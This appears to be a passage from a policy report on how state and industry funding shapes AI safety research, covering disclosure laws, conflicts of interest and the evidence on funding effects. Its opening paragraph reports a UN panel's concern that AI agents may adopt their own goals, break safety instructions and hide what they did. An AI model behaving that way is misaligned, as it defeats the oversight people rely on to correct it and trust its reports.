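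Four days before the Byline Times article, the panel published an assessment of the Hugging Face attack. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its gravest concern, which is that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The assessment was critical of the industry, so if investors in AI companies hoped that ties to the panel would bring leniency, they did not get it here.

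However, the finding strengthens the case for alternatives such as LawZero's, which gives Bengio an institutional interest in alarming conclusions. He may also have ties to investors who would prefer reassuring ones, but the two interests don't cancel out. He may be right about training methods, and 39 other experts share responsibility for the panel's work. Still, a useful declaration of interests would cover the funding of members' own research as well as shares and company salaries.

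The UN may already hold much of this information. Kahl reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interests before nominating them and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where necessary. This would make the panel's approach more like that of the climate panel (IPCC), which reviews confidential disclosures, than that of the European Medicines Agency, which publishes members' forms in a searchable database. The UN does not appear to have published panel members' declarations or changed its rules since the two criticisms.

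Part of the difficulty goes back to the panel's creation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution with no process for setting the panel's rules. At the IPCC, all member states meet to set the rules on conflicts of interest. That gives governments more control, and they also approve the IPCC's main summary line by line. The UN's AI panel may have escaped that kind of political editing in exchange for weaker rules about its members.

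### Compared with Gulf funding

The same four tests give different results for different kinds of state money.

| Test | Alignment Project | UN panel | Gulf funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open budget | Total and OpenAI's amount public; other partners' amounts missing | Donors public; amounts missing | MBZUAI's payment for the MIT programme not public |
| Free press | Journalists can investigate without fear of prison | Depends on the country; British reporters investigated freely | The UAE has jailed people for what they wrote |
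| Independent selection | Institute staff shortlist; a separate panel assesses | UN bodies review; member states appoint | MIT and MBZUAI jointly choose projects; Sheikh Tahnoon chose most of MBZUAI's board |
| Freedom to criticise | Peers and MPs question the government openly | Academics and journalists criticise it openly | Risky in the UAE; much safer at a university abroad |

The democratic arrangements are weakest on disclosing budgets. MIT has not published the value of its MBZUAI programme, but the same objection applies to the UN panel, whose donors include three democracies. Britain does better, partly because a member of the Lords could ask what LawZero received and get a figure. Abu Dhabi has no elected opposition to put such a question to Sheikh Tahnoon.

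Press freedom makes a larger difference. Reporters used Norway's open-records law to learn what Norway wanted from an American think tank, but only stolen emails revealed what the UAE had discussed with another. In Britain, a parliamentary committee planned to publish its letter about Clifford and the government's reply. Exposure gives the people responsible a reason to deal with a conflict of interest, though it doesn't remove the conflict.

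Selection is harder to compare. Britain uses an independent panel, but officials decide which proposals reach it. MBZUAI's staff can choose their own topics within a budget, but people close to the state decide who runs the university. The state therefore has more influence over individual projects in Britain and more over careers in the UAE. Influence over careers probably matters more to a researcher thinking of studying surveillance.

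Researchers' freedom to criticise a government depends on where they work as well as who funds them. A professor at MIT with MBZUAI money can condemn the Emirati police and risk only the grant, but a researcher in Abu Dhabi who published the same criticism could lose their job or residence permit, or go to prison, even if their funder was in London.

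## How funding can change research and messaging, and what the evidence shows

A funder can change what the public learns from research without anyone falsifying a result. Money affects which questions researchers ask, who gets a job, what people avoid saying, how they present their findings and when they publish. Medical researchers have studied these effects for decades, mostly in research funded by companies. There is much less evidence about AI research, and even less about states as funders.

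### Five mechanisms

| Mechanism | Cause | Effect | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | The funder pays for some topics and ignores others | Knowledge grows unevenly | An institution's topics shift after the money arrives |
| Hiring | Grants create posts for people whose work suits the funder | The institution's average view moves, though nobody changes their mind | New staff hold different views from those who left or failed to get a post |
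| Avoidance | Researchers fear losing a grant, job or visa | True and relevant statements go unsaid | People speak more freely after they leave, or in anonymous interviews |
| Framing | Authors choose comparisons and wording that suit the funder | Conclusions sound better than the data | The summary does not match the results |
| Publication | A funder or manager blocks or delays a paper | Unwelcome findings arrive late or never | Finished studies have no paper, or unwelcome ones take longer to appear |

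Suppose a ministry offers a research group $2 million to study AI and public safety. The call for proposals mentions fraud and traffic accidents, so the group doesn't propose to study how the police monitor protests. It hires two specialists in fraud detection and nobody who knows surveillance law. One member suspects that the ministry's fraud software wrongly flags migrants, but doesn't mention this in a talk because the grant is up for renewal. When the group tests the software, it finds 90% accuracy overall and 70% for migrants, but reports only the overall figure in the summary. The ministry then asks the group to delay publishing the paper until after a budget debate.

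Everything the group published was true. Readers could catch the misleading summary by checking it against the data, but they would need the group's emails to learn about the delay, and someone would probably have to admit what happened with the talk. Research on funding is limited in the same way, because there is far more evidence about published results than about what people decided not to say.

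### Choosing the questions and the people

Lawsuits forced the tobacco industry to release internal documents, which provide unusually good evidence of how funders can influence which questions researchers study. In the 1950s, American cigarette companies set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research to pay independent scientists to study smoking and health. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts that most of the council's money went to research unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. Lawyers often chose the projects. They rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and preferred studies of other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds.

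By 1986 the council could cite more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Many of those papers were good science, so a reviewer checking them individually would have found little wrong.

Food companies appear to have made similar choices. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of food industry-sponsored research projects. About 40% of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of conditions such as obesity and diabetes, and 10% looked at highly processed food. This split suits companies that sell processed food, though it would be more informative if compared with the same figures for projects without industry funding.

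Fabbri and colleagues also reviewed the wider evidence on how sponsors affect research agendas. They found 36 studies from different fields:

- Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and found that industry favoured products and activities it could sell.
- Seven used internal company documents, which showed companies steering whole fields towards topics that helped their legal and policy positions.
- Ten used surveys or interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that a sponsor could influence their priorities.

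Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told a workshop that sponsors' agendas rarely matched public health needs, according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

The internal documents are the strongest evidence here because they show intent. The topic comparisons have an obvious alternative explanation, since a company has good reason to study the drugs it makes. Researchers also disagree about how far company money has skewed universities' agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that much of the work on both sides relies on surveys, interviews or case studies, and that researchers may not notice what influences them.

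There is less direct evidence about hiring. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* compares industry sponsorship to a megaphone that amplifies interests already in line with the sponsor's. In this view, a scientist can hold the same honest opinion for 30 years while the sponsor's money brings her a larger laboratory, more students and a bigger audience. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a paper on researchers who took alcohol-industry money early in their careers, notes that few studies have examined how researchers decide whether to seek such funding.

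### Drug trials

The best numerical evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research. The review combined studies that compared company-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with trials that had other funding. It included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

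The main results are risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers combined | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
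| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not stated |

A funding effect is a measured association between who pays for research and what it concludes. Here, a ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The result on harms is inconclusive because its interval runs from well below 1 to well above it. The ratio of 0.83 is the best evidence of framing because it shows that sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own data less often than independent studies' conclusions did.

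Poor technique does not explain the difference. Sponsored trials were about as good as the others at assigning patients at random and keeping track of them, and they more often reported satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But a company can gain an advantage before the trial begins by choosing what to compare its drug with. *The intersections of industry* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial comparing a new painkiller with a placebo would not show whether the painkiller works better than aspirin.

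Bero, the senior author of the Cochrane review, said it provided "definitive evidence" that drug-company funding biases results, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). But the review graded its evidence only moderate for results and low for conclusions. Some of the gap may also exist because companies are good at picking drugs that work, not because funding distorts the findings.

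The association between industry sponsorship and positive outcomes is well established for drug trials as a whole, but it does not appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that five of 11 studies in surgery found an association and six did not. Most of the 11 did not search for trials systematically, which makes their findings less reliable.

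### When a government pays

Governments also fund research on questions they have a stake in, such as whether their own health programmes work. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) surveyed authors of trials that tried to improve diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking or substance use. They asked about seven kinds of pressure from funders, including requests to change a conclusion, leave out a finding or wait until after an election. Authors of 104 of the 208 eligible trials replied. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 (18%) reported at least one kind of pressure.

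Pressure was most common among authors funded by government agencies whose main job was not research, such as health departments. Nine of these authors (28%) reported an incident, compared with five (19%) of those funded by dedicated government research agencies. No author with only industry or philanthropic funding reported one.

The ranking is suggestive at most. After adjusting for other differences, McCrabb and colleagues estimated that the odds of an incident were 2.2 times as high with a health department or similar agency as with a research agency, with an interval of 0.4 to 12. Because some authors did not reply, the overall rate could be anywhere from 9%, if none of them had experienced pressure, to 59%, if all of them had. The survey also sampled only published trials, so it missed any study that a funder had suppressed completely.

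Delaying publication can matter as much as banning it. McCrabb and colleagues cite an inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a former British judge, who found that Parliament made an important decision on minimum alcohol prices without key findings because the Department of Health had deliberately delayed their publication. Researchers also hold back results themselves. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* describes a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists in which 20% had delayed a publication by over six months. Of these, 28% did so to slow the spread of "undesired results". They make up between 5% and 6% of all respondents and include people who acted without any request from a sponsor.

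Senior, Teimouri and colleagues (2025), in *How governments influence public health research*, searched for every account of such influence and narrowed 6,890 documents to 17, which described 126 ways for a government to influence a project. Some were direct, such as blocking a paper or removing staff. Others were indirect, such as threatening a contract, or subtle, such as keeping researchers in insecure jobs. Thirteen of the 17 documents reported negative influence. A few reported benefits. For example, in an Australian programme on sexually transmitted infections, officials helped to set priorities and made the research more useful.

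Senior and colleagues could not estimate how common such interference is. Nearly all their documents came from Britain and Australia, and none was published in a Gulf state. The concentration in Britain and Australia probably reflects where academics can complain about officials more than where officials interfere most.

A democratic government can also steer research openly. *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026), by the American education research organisation Ithaka S+R, introduces a national survey with 4,003 responses. The report notes that the Trump administration cancelled grants it had already awarded, withheld money from entire universities and required new grants to follow its policy against diversity programmes. Ithaka S+R also says that data on how such policies affect researchers' agendas are scarce. The cancellations show what the government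 chose to stop funding, but not how many researchers have since dropped a topic to protect a grant.

### Think tanks and self-censorship

The closest parallel to think tanks that advise on chip exports is in nuclear weapons policy, where governments and arms companies fund advice on a subject that affects them. *No such thing as a free donation?* found that, of 45 of the world's top foreign policy think tanks, 91% took money from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence and 58% from companies that help to make or maintain nuclear weapons. The study counts 39 such governments, including every NATO member, so few think tanks were likely to have avoided them all.

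Because nearly every think tank in the sample took this money, the study has no useful comparison group. Its evidence of influence comes from interviews with nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants for funders. All but one or two of the analysts said they censored themselves. When asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one replied, "all the time".

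Direct censorship seemed rarer. One researcher said a director had cancelled a whole project under pressure from its main funder. Another said a think tank had closed after its largest donor, a government, suddenly withdrew its money over critical work on nuclear deterrence. These are anonymous accounts from one side, and the interviewees were not chosen to represent the whole field.

The grant managers' testimony is more telling because they had less reason to complain. A former manager for a foreign ministry called the power to refuse future funding its "main deterrent" against criticism. A former manager for a defence ministry said funding potential critics was "a good option" for anyone who wanted to avoid a debate. An arms company's sponsorship manager had little interest in the research and valued the benefit to the company's "brand".

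The analysts disagreed about whether several donors are safer than one, which bears on FAR.AI's claim that its mix of funders protects its independence. One thought variety increased intellectual freedom. Another said that because donors had conflicting interests, every argument had to be watered down until nobody could object to it.

The study concludes that funders influence research less by pressuring individual authors than by deciding who gets to write. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute puts more emphasis on censorship and paid research. In *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman, 2023), he argues that the interests of the most generous funders can dominate policy debates. But large, famous think tanks attract both corporate donations and calls from journalists, so their prominence in a debate is weak evidence that the donations caused that prominence.

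### Studies of AI research

Researchers studying AI funding first looked at money from companies. Abdalla and Abdalla collected data up to April 2020 on 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had received such funding. The count rose to 32 of 33 when they included past jobs at the companies and company support for graduate study.

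If none of the ethics researchers with unknown funding had taken company money, the share with direct funding would fall to 39%, and if all of them had, it would rise to 71%. Companies do not seem to have favoured ethics researchers, because 58% of all AI professors with known funding had also taken their money.

Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's, but acknowledged that they could not prove the companies intended to influence academics. They documented financial ties but did not test whether professors with company money reached different conclusions. They found that ten of 17 opinion articles on AI and society in Nature and Science had an author with such ties. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, describe this result more broadly, as 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social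 implications in "top AI journals".

In their own, much larger study, Gnewuch and Ruas examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified funders from the acknowledgements. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, and public or nonprofit bodies funded 51%. The rest acknowledged no funding. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

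Company-funded papers had a disproportionate influence. Their median citation count was 86, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and ten for papers with no funding. Companies may have caused some of this difference by supplying computing power and useful data, or they may have backed researchers who were already successful. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that funding explains 13.3% of the variation. The usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

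Subject matter differs little by funding source. Ten academic fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, 75% in papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72% in unfunded papers. Company-funded work drew somewhat more on linguistics, and publicly or nonprofit-funded work more on theory. This is modest evidence that companies narrow the agenda, but the categories are too broad to show the choices that matter most for safety. For example, a paper on making chatbots more persuasive and a paper on measuring the danger of persuasive chatbots might cite the same fields.

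Companies also change the field by hiring. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research in which a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. When a professor leaves for a company, the university may lose their future papers, students and potential criticism. A study of university grants would not measure these losses.

None of these studies measures whether state funding changes AI safety research. Gnewuch and Ruas put public and nonprofit funders in one group, so a Gulf ministry, a British research council and a private foundation would all count as the same kind of funder. They also do not separate safety papers from other papers. Their data end in 2022, before the Gulf funds bought Anthropic shares and before the MIT–MBZUAI programme. States are still too important to leave out, since the three most frequent funders in their data were the European Union's Horizon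 2020 programme, a British research council and the German Research Foundation.

### An invented test with 60 reports

Suppose a researcher collects 60 reports on AI chip exports, each from a different institution. Half of the institutions take money from a Gulf government. Of their 30 reports, 18 favour looser export rules, compared with 12 of the 30 reports from the other institutions. The shares are:

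- with Gulf money: 18 ÷ 30 = 60%
- without it: 12 ÷ 30 = 40%

The ratio is 60% ÷ 40% = 1.5, larger than any of the ratios for drug trials. But with only 60 reports, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 2.5, so the data are compatible with no difference.

Collecting 6,000 reports would deal with chance, but it would not show that the money changed anyone's mind. Before any grants, 30 of the 60 institutions might already have favoured looser rules. The government might then have funded 18 of those and 12 of the others because it prefers recipients that agree with it. Even if no institution changed its position, 18 of the 30 funded institutions would favour looser rules, compared with 12 of the 30 unfunded ones, so selection alone would produce the whole ratio of 1.5.

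To separate selection from influence, the researcher could compare each institution's last report before the grants with its first report afterwards. The researcher would need to make the same comparison for unfunded institutions, because a war or a new Chinese chip might change everyone's views at once. The table shows how four different histories could lead to the same final count.

| What happened | Funded reports for looser rules, before and after | Other reports for looser rules, before and after | Extra change among the funded |
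|---|---|---|---|
| The government chose its friends | 18, then 18 | 12, then 12 | None |
| The money changed positions | 12, then 18 | 12, then 12 | 6 reports, or 20 percentage points |
| It chose its friends, and news moved everyone | 15, then 18 | 9, then 12 | None |
| Some selection and some influence | 15, then 18 | 12, then 12 | 3 reports, or 10 percentage points |

This method is much better than a single comparison, but its results can still mislead. An institution might soften its position to win a grant, and because the change would come before the funding, influence would look like selection. A government might also notice institutions that were already moving toward its position and fund them just before the shift became visible, so the funding would appear to have caused it. Several years of earlier reports would help to reveal both patterns.

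Staff changes also complicate the result. If an institution uses the grant to hire five people who always favoured looser rules, the money will change what it publishes even though no author has changed their mind. Tracking individual authors as well as institutions would show whether the change came from hiring or persuasion.

The end of a grant provides another test. If an institution became more critical of the government soon after losing its funding, and similar institutions did not, that would suggest the grant had discouraged criticism. The institution could also have been angry about losing the grant, or the government could have ended it because it expected the criticism.

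### From drug companies to states

The drug evidence applies best when a developer pays for tests of its own AI models, because the sponsor owns the product, wants a good result and can influence which tests the evaluators run. A state that owns shares in the developer adds to a conflict of interest that would exist anyway. Even for these tests, the ratio of 1.27 can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, because drug trials have patients, control groups and fairly standard outcomes, while AI safety researchers still disagree about what a good test would be.

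The comparison with drug research is looser for policy advice. A state that wants chips favours a particular conclusion, as a drug company does, but no trial can establish the correct export policy. Researchers can honestly hold a wide range of views, so a funder has more room to choose people who already agree with it. This selection makes the effect of funding harder to measure in think tanks than in drug trials.

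When a state funds research to improve its reputation, the tobacco companies are a better comparison. In a Mississippi trial in 1990, jurors received a list of all the universities and medical schools that the Council for Tobacco Research had supported. The industry could use the list as evidence of social responsibility regardless of what the scientists had found. Likewise, a government that wants to be associated with a respected university has no reason to distort a paper about protein structures, because an obviously biased paper would do less for its reputation.

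A state may also want researchers to stay silent about subjects such as surveillance, and the Cochrane method would miss that. Lundh and colleagues could compare favourable and unfavourable trials because both existed. If researchers avoid studying how a government monitors its critics, there are no results to classify, and their papers on other subjects may still be excellent. The surveys of government-funded health researchers and the interviews with nuclear analysts are more useful because participants were asked what they had withheld.

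The health studies may understate the pressure on someone who works in Abu Dhabi, because the UAE has jailed academics, and may overstate it for a tenured professor in Massachusetts with several other grants.

To check whether funding led a group to avoid a topic, an investigator would have to estimate what the group would have studied without the money. The best guide is what similar groups study. Suppose the share of a university's AI papers that covered state surveillance fell from 8% to 2% after a Gulf grant but stayed near 8% at comparable universities. Interviews might help explain the fall by showing whether the researchers had lost interest, moved away or become afraid, if those still living in the funder's country could answer safely.

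## Disclosure rules and safeguards, and what they miss

American disclosure rules for payments from foreign governments depend on who receives the money. Suppose a Gulf ministry spent $2 million on AI in September 2026. If the money went to an American university, the university would have to report it, and the public should be able to learn which country paid. An AI safety nonprofit that received the same money would have to name the ministry only to the tax authority, which keeps donors' names confidential.

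### Universities

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities to disclose gifts from, and contracts with, a foreign source worth $250,000 or more in a calendar year. Universities report twice a year, so a payment in September 2026 must be reported by 31 January 2027. The law does not forbid any gift, and the Department of Education describes its job as ensuring full disclosure, not deciding which foreign bodies may give.

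How much a university must disclose depends on who pays. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) explains that a university reports the total from each foreign government, but only the total per country for other foreign sources. A payment from an Emirati ministry should therefore appear as government money, while one from a private Emirati company would appear only as money from the UAE.

Some payers, such as the partly state-owned G42, are hard to classify. The Department of Education's *Frequently Asked Questions* tell universities to select every category that applies, and give the example of a foreign university that operates under a government's direction or control. That description seems to fit MBZUAI, which pays for research at MIT. Hunton's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities* reports that in September 2026 the US government opened investigations into Duke University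 and the University of North Dakota, partly over claims that they had reported government bodies as non-governmental.

Universities must also describe certain conditions on the money, such as a requirement to hire faculty or set up a research centre. The department expects them to give at least the general subject of the research, not just the word "research". But they need not disclose every condition. The legal definition of a restricted gift does not mention a sponsor's right to read papers before publication, own the software or withdraw early, which are among the most important terms in a contract for safety research.

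Whether a university must report foreign money can depend as much on the form of the payment as on the amount. Suppose the ministry spreads its $2 million over ten years, at $200,000 a year, and has no other dealings with the university. If the payments are gifts, the university never has to report them, because each year's total is below $250,000. The department does advise universities to look closely at gifts that seem designed to avoid disclosure. If the payments are made under a contract, the university must report the full $2 million after signing. A non-binding memorandum with a foreign university usually requires no report.

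The department has collected foreign funders' names since 2020 without publishing them, according to Debevoise's *Recent Developments in Requirements for Disclosure of Foreign Funding by Universities* (2026). It planned to release them all in July 2026 but repeatedly postponed the release. On 14 July it said it would name only 92 entities already on US government lists, according to the Department of Education's *Reporting Deadline for Section 117 of the Higher Education Act of 1965* (2026). It published those names the next day.

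The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities, sued on 1 October to stop the wider release. That day, Judge Tanya Chutkan blocked the release of names that AAU members had reported. She found that the association would probably succeed in arguing that the department had acted arbitrarily after promising confidentiality in writing for six years, according to PJ Media's *Universities Report Billions From Abroad. Now the Fight Is Over the Names* (2026). In November she granted a preliminary injunction, as NASFAA's *AAU Wins Preliminary Injunction and Stay in Lawsuit to Block Release* confirms, but universities must still report the money.

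Some funders' names become public anyway. Neetu Arnold of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, filed more than 100 public records requests and obtained donors' names for 12 AAU members. In *The Debate Over Foreign Money in Higher Education*, Arnold points out that New York has required universities to disclose foreign funds since 1984. The public may therefore learn more about a gift to a university in one state than about the same gift in another.

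### Think tanks and foreign agents

Section 117 does not cover think tanks. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) may, depending on what a think tank does for a foreign government rather than how much money it receives. A think tank that received $2 million from a foreign ministry as general support would probably not have to register. If the money paid for lobbying Congress on chip exports, the think tank probably would have to register, and the public could read its agreement with the ministry and reports of its activities.

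The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) exempts people who engage only in genuine academic or scientific work. However, the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Exemptions under sections 3(d) and (e) of the Act* withdraws that exemption from anyone who engages in political activities "for or in the interests of his foreign principal". A foreign ministry could fund a study of protein structures under the exemption without much difficulty. A study recommending more chips for the ministry's country would be harder to exempt, even if its authors reached that conclusion honestly.

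The Justice Department issues advisory opinions on particular arrangements, which apply only to the organisations that asked for them. In one 2022 opinion, an organisation lost the academic exemption partly because it described its work as public diplomacy intended to create friendship towards a foreign country, according to Torres Trade Law. In December 2025 the department allowed the exemption for a planned American nonprofit that a foreign nonprofit was helping to create, according to ICNL, a legal group that works on civil society. Responsible Statecraft compared another 2022 opinion with the drone study that the UAE commissioned from CNAS, but acknowledged that the opinion did not automatically apply to CNAS or other think tanks.

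Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* describes a 2024 opinion that could affect AI conferences. An American nonprofit had agreed with a foreign research institute to host a conference abroad and pay the travel costs of American policymakers and journalists. The Justice Department told the nonprofit to register as a foreign agent solely because of these payments, even though the money was its own. An AI safety group that made a similar agreement with an institute in Abu Dhabi might also have to register. If the Emirati hosts paid the travel costs directly, the same reasoning might not apply, although their money would then be a more obvious source of influence.

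FARA enforcement is uneven. In February 2025 the attorney general limited criminal charges under the act to cases resembling traditional espionage, but left civil enforcement in place. Later that year the Justice Department published 17 advisory opinions, several of which interpreted exemptions narrowly, then removed them within a week. In August 2026 it said it was considering a final rule that would widen some exemptions used by companies and law firms, but gave no publication date, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026).

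Prosecutors have charged at least one prominent think tank scholar under FARA. In 2024 they accused Sue Mi Terry, a Korea specialist and former CIA analyst, of acting as an unregistered agent of South Korea, which she denied. The Justice Department has since deferred the prosecution, according to a headline on FARA.us's *DOJ Finally Publishes Proposed Revisions to FARA Regulations*. A think tank that wrongly failed to register would now more likely receive a letter from the department than a criminal charge.

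The US House rules in force in December 2026 separately require non-government witnesses at committee hearings to disclose payments from foreign governments over the previous 36 months if the payments relate to the subject of the hearing. This includes payments to an organisation the witness represents. The committee publishes the amount and the country. But a scholar who testifies on her own behalf can leave out her employer's grants, and a think tank can argue that general support does not relate to any particular hearing. The Senate has no equivalent rule that covers all its committees.

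### Nonprofits and company shares

An American AI safety nonprofit usually files an annual tax return, Form 990. Its Schedule B lists donors who gave $5,000 or more, though the threshold is higher for many publicly supported charities. The public copy can omit donors' names and addresses but normally includes the amounts. The return also has a public line for government grants, which combines money from American and foreign governments. A reader might therefore see a $2 million contribution and a matching figure for government grants without learning which government paid.

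The ministry could avoid even this by buying shares. A private AI developer can sell it $2 million in shares without announcing the sale. An investor in a publicly traded developer generally has to disclose its stake individually once it holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares. At Anthropic's listing valuation of about $1.5 trillion, 5% of the company would cost about $75 billion, and $2 million would buy roughly 0.0001%. But investment managers with more than $100 million in American listed shares report their holdings each quarter, so the public can learn about some stakes well below 5%.

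The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) would probably not add much here. In a December 2024 opinion, the Justice Department considered a foreign ambassador's plan to invest $200,000 for a 20% stake in an American film company. It found that the investment would make the company his agent but that a commercial exemption applied, according to Morrison Foerster.

| Use of the $2 million | Who must report what | What the public can see |
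|---|---|---|
| Gift to a university | University reports the amount, country and government source, and some conditions | Most of this, though the ministry's name may be missing |
| General support for a think tank | Think tank names the donor to the tax authority | Usually the amount, but not the donor |
| Advocacy by a think tank at the ministry's request | Think tank registers with the Justice Department | The agreement, payments and activities |
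| Think tank work related to a House hearing | Witness reports the payment if representing the think tank | Amount and country |
| Grant to a safety nonprofit | Nonprofit names the donor to the tax authority | Usually the amount, but not the donor |
| Shares in a private developer | Usually no public report | Only what the buyer or company announces |
| Shares in a listed developer | No separate report for such a small stake | Possibly a large investor's quarterly holdings |

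Under these rules, the public learns least about safety nonprofits and small shareholdings. Disclosure may burden a university more than a nonprofit, even though a $2 million gift would be a tiny part of a large university's budget and could be most of a small nonprofit's.

### The same grant through an intermediary

Now suppose the ministry gives its $2 million to an American donor-advised fund, which passes it to the safety nonprofit on the ministry's recommendation. The nonprofit lists the fund on Schedule B, and the fund's public tax return lists its grant to the nonprofit. The fund also reports the ministry's contribution to the tax authority, but the public version of its return does not name the ministry.

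An outsider can now trace the fund's payment to the nonprofit, but not the ministry's payment to the fund. The nonprofit no longer reports the $2 million as a government grant, as it would have if the ministry had paid it directly. The fund includes the money in its government grants total, but that does not show where the money went next. If the fund manages billions of dollars for thousands of donors, nobody could match the two payments by amount alone.

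Disclosure depends heavily on the type of intermediary. Private foundations, unlike most charities, must publish their major contributors' names on their tax returns. If the ministry sent the money through a private foundation, a reader could see both the ministry's payment to the foundation and the foundation's payment to the nonprofit. But if the foundation had other sources of income, this would not prove that the first payment funded the second.

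Universities, unlike nonprofits, have a duty to check who is behind an intermediary. In its frequently asked questions, the Department of Education gives the example of a Delaware foundation controlled by an organisation in Qatar. A university that signs a $1.5 million contract with the foundation has to report the Qatari organisation and list Qatar as the country. The university should also check the source of a large gift from its alumni association, since the money may have come from a foreign donor.

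However, the department accepts that some money cannot be traced, particularly when donors have given up control over how a trust or other body spends it. Donors to a donor-advised fund give up legal control but can still recommend grants. A university might reasonably treat the fund as the source if the fund chose to make the grant itself, but should look further if a ministry arranged it. The ministry may have done so in a conversation that left no public record.

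### Rules in Britain and the European Union

The UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began in July 2025. It requires people and organisations to register any arrangement in which a foreign power directs them to carry out political influence activities in Britain, such as lobbying ministers or publishing material intended to affect a government decision. They generally have 28 days to register, and most of these entries are public.

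The scheme is better at revealing instructions than financial dependence. If the Gulf ministry gave a British think tank $2 million without asking for anything, the think tank would not have to register, because funding alone does not count as direction. It would have to register if the ministry told it to lobby for chip sales as a condition of the grant. The scheme has a stricter tier that covers a wider range of activities, but at its launch that tier applied to Russia and Iran, not the Arab Gulf states.

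In December 2023 the European Commission proposed a directive that would require organisations providing lobbying services for non-EU governments to join a national register and disclose the client and its annual payments. The proposal distinguishes payment for lobbying from general support for an organisation's work. It places no new legal duty on a Brussels think tank by itself, because the European Parliament and the member states must first agree on the directive, and each state must then put it into national law.

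Civil society groups opposed the European proposal because governments might use a foreign funding register to stigmatise their critics. Georgia gave them a strong example in 2024, when it required organisations with more than 20% foreign funding to register as pursuing the interests of a foreign power. The European proposal is considerably narrower because it covers services performed for a government rather than foreign funding in general. But a government that wants to harass an organisation may easily ignore that distinction.

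### Conferences and journals

NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, requires accepted papers to disclose funding that supported the work and authors' related financial interests from the previous 36 months. If the ministry's $2 million paid for a university project, a NeurIPS paper from that project should name the ministry or the body that passed on its money, but does not have to include the amount. Reviewers do not see the disclosure, since it could help them identify the authors.

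Leading scientific journals go further on some points. Nature's publisher asks authors to declare competing interests and any specific role funders played in the research. Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose disclosure form covers direct support for a paper as well as other grants, consulting fees and shares. The committee also tells authors to avoid agreements that let a sponsor block access to the data or interfere with publication.

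Conference and journal rules put the disclosure in the paper, so a reader of a paper on AI surveillance does not need to search a university's annual report to find the sponsor. But the rules apply only to work that a conference or journal accepts, so they do not cover a think tank's policy memo or a project that the funder rejected. Gnewuch and Ruas found no acknowledged funding in nearly 40% of AI conference papers, though a missing acknowledgement does not always mean that the work had no funding.

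### What happens when advisers disclose

Disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could inspect the jars more closely, sent the guessers a suggested value.

The guessers earned more when they were accurate. Some advisers also earned more when their guesser was accurate, but others earned more when the guess was too high. Half of the advisers who gained from high guesses had this incentive disclosed to their guesser.

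| Advisers' incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for an accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Paid for a high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Paid for a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

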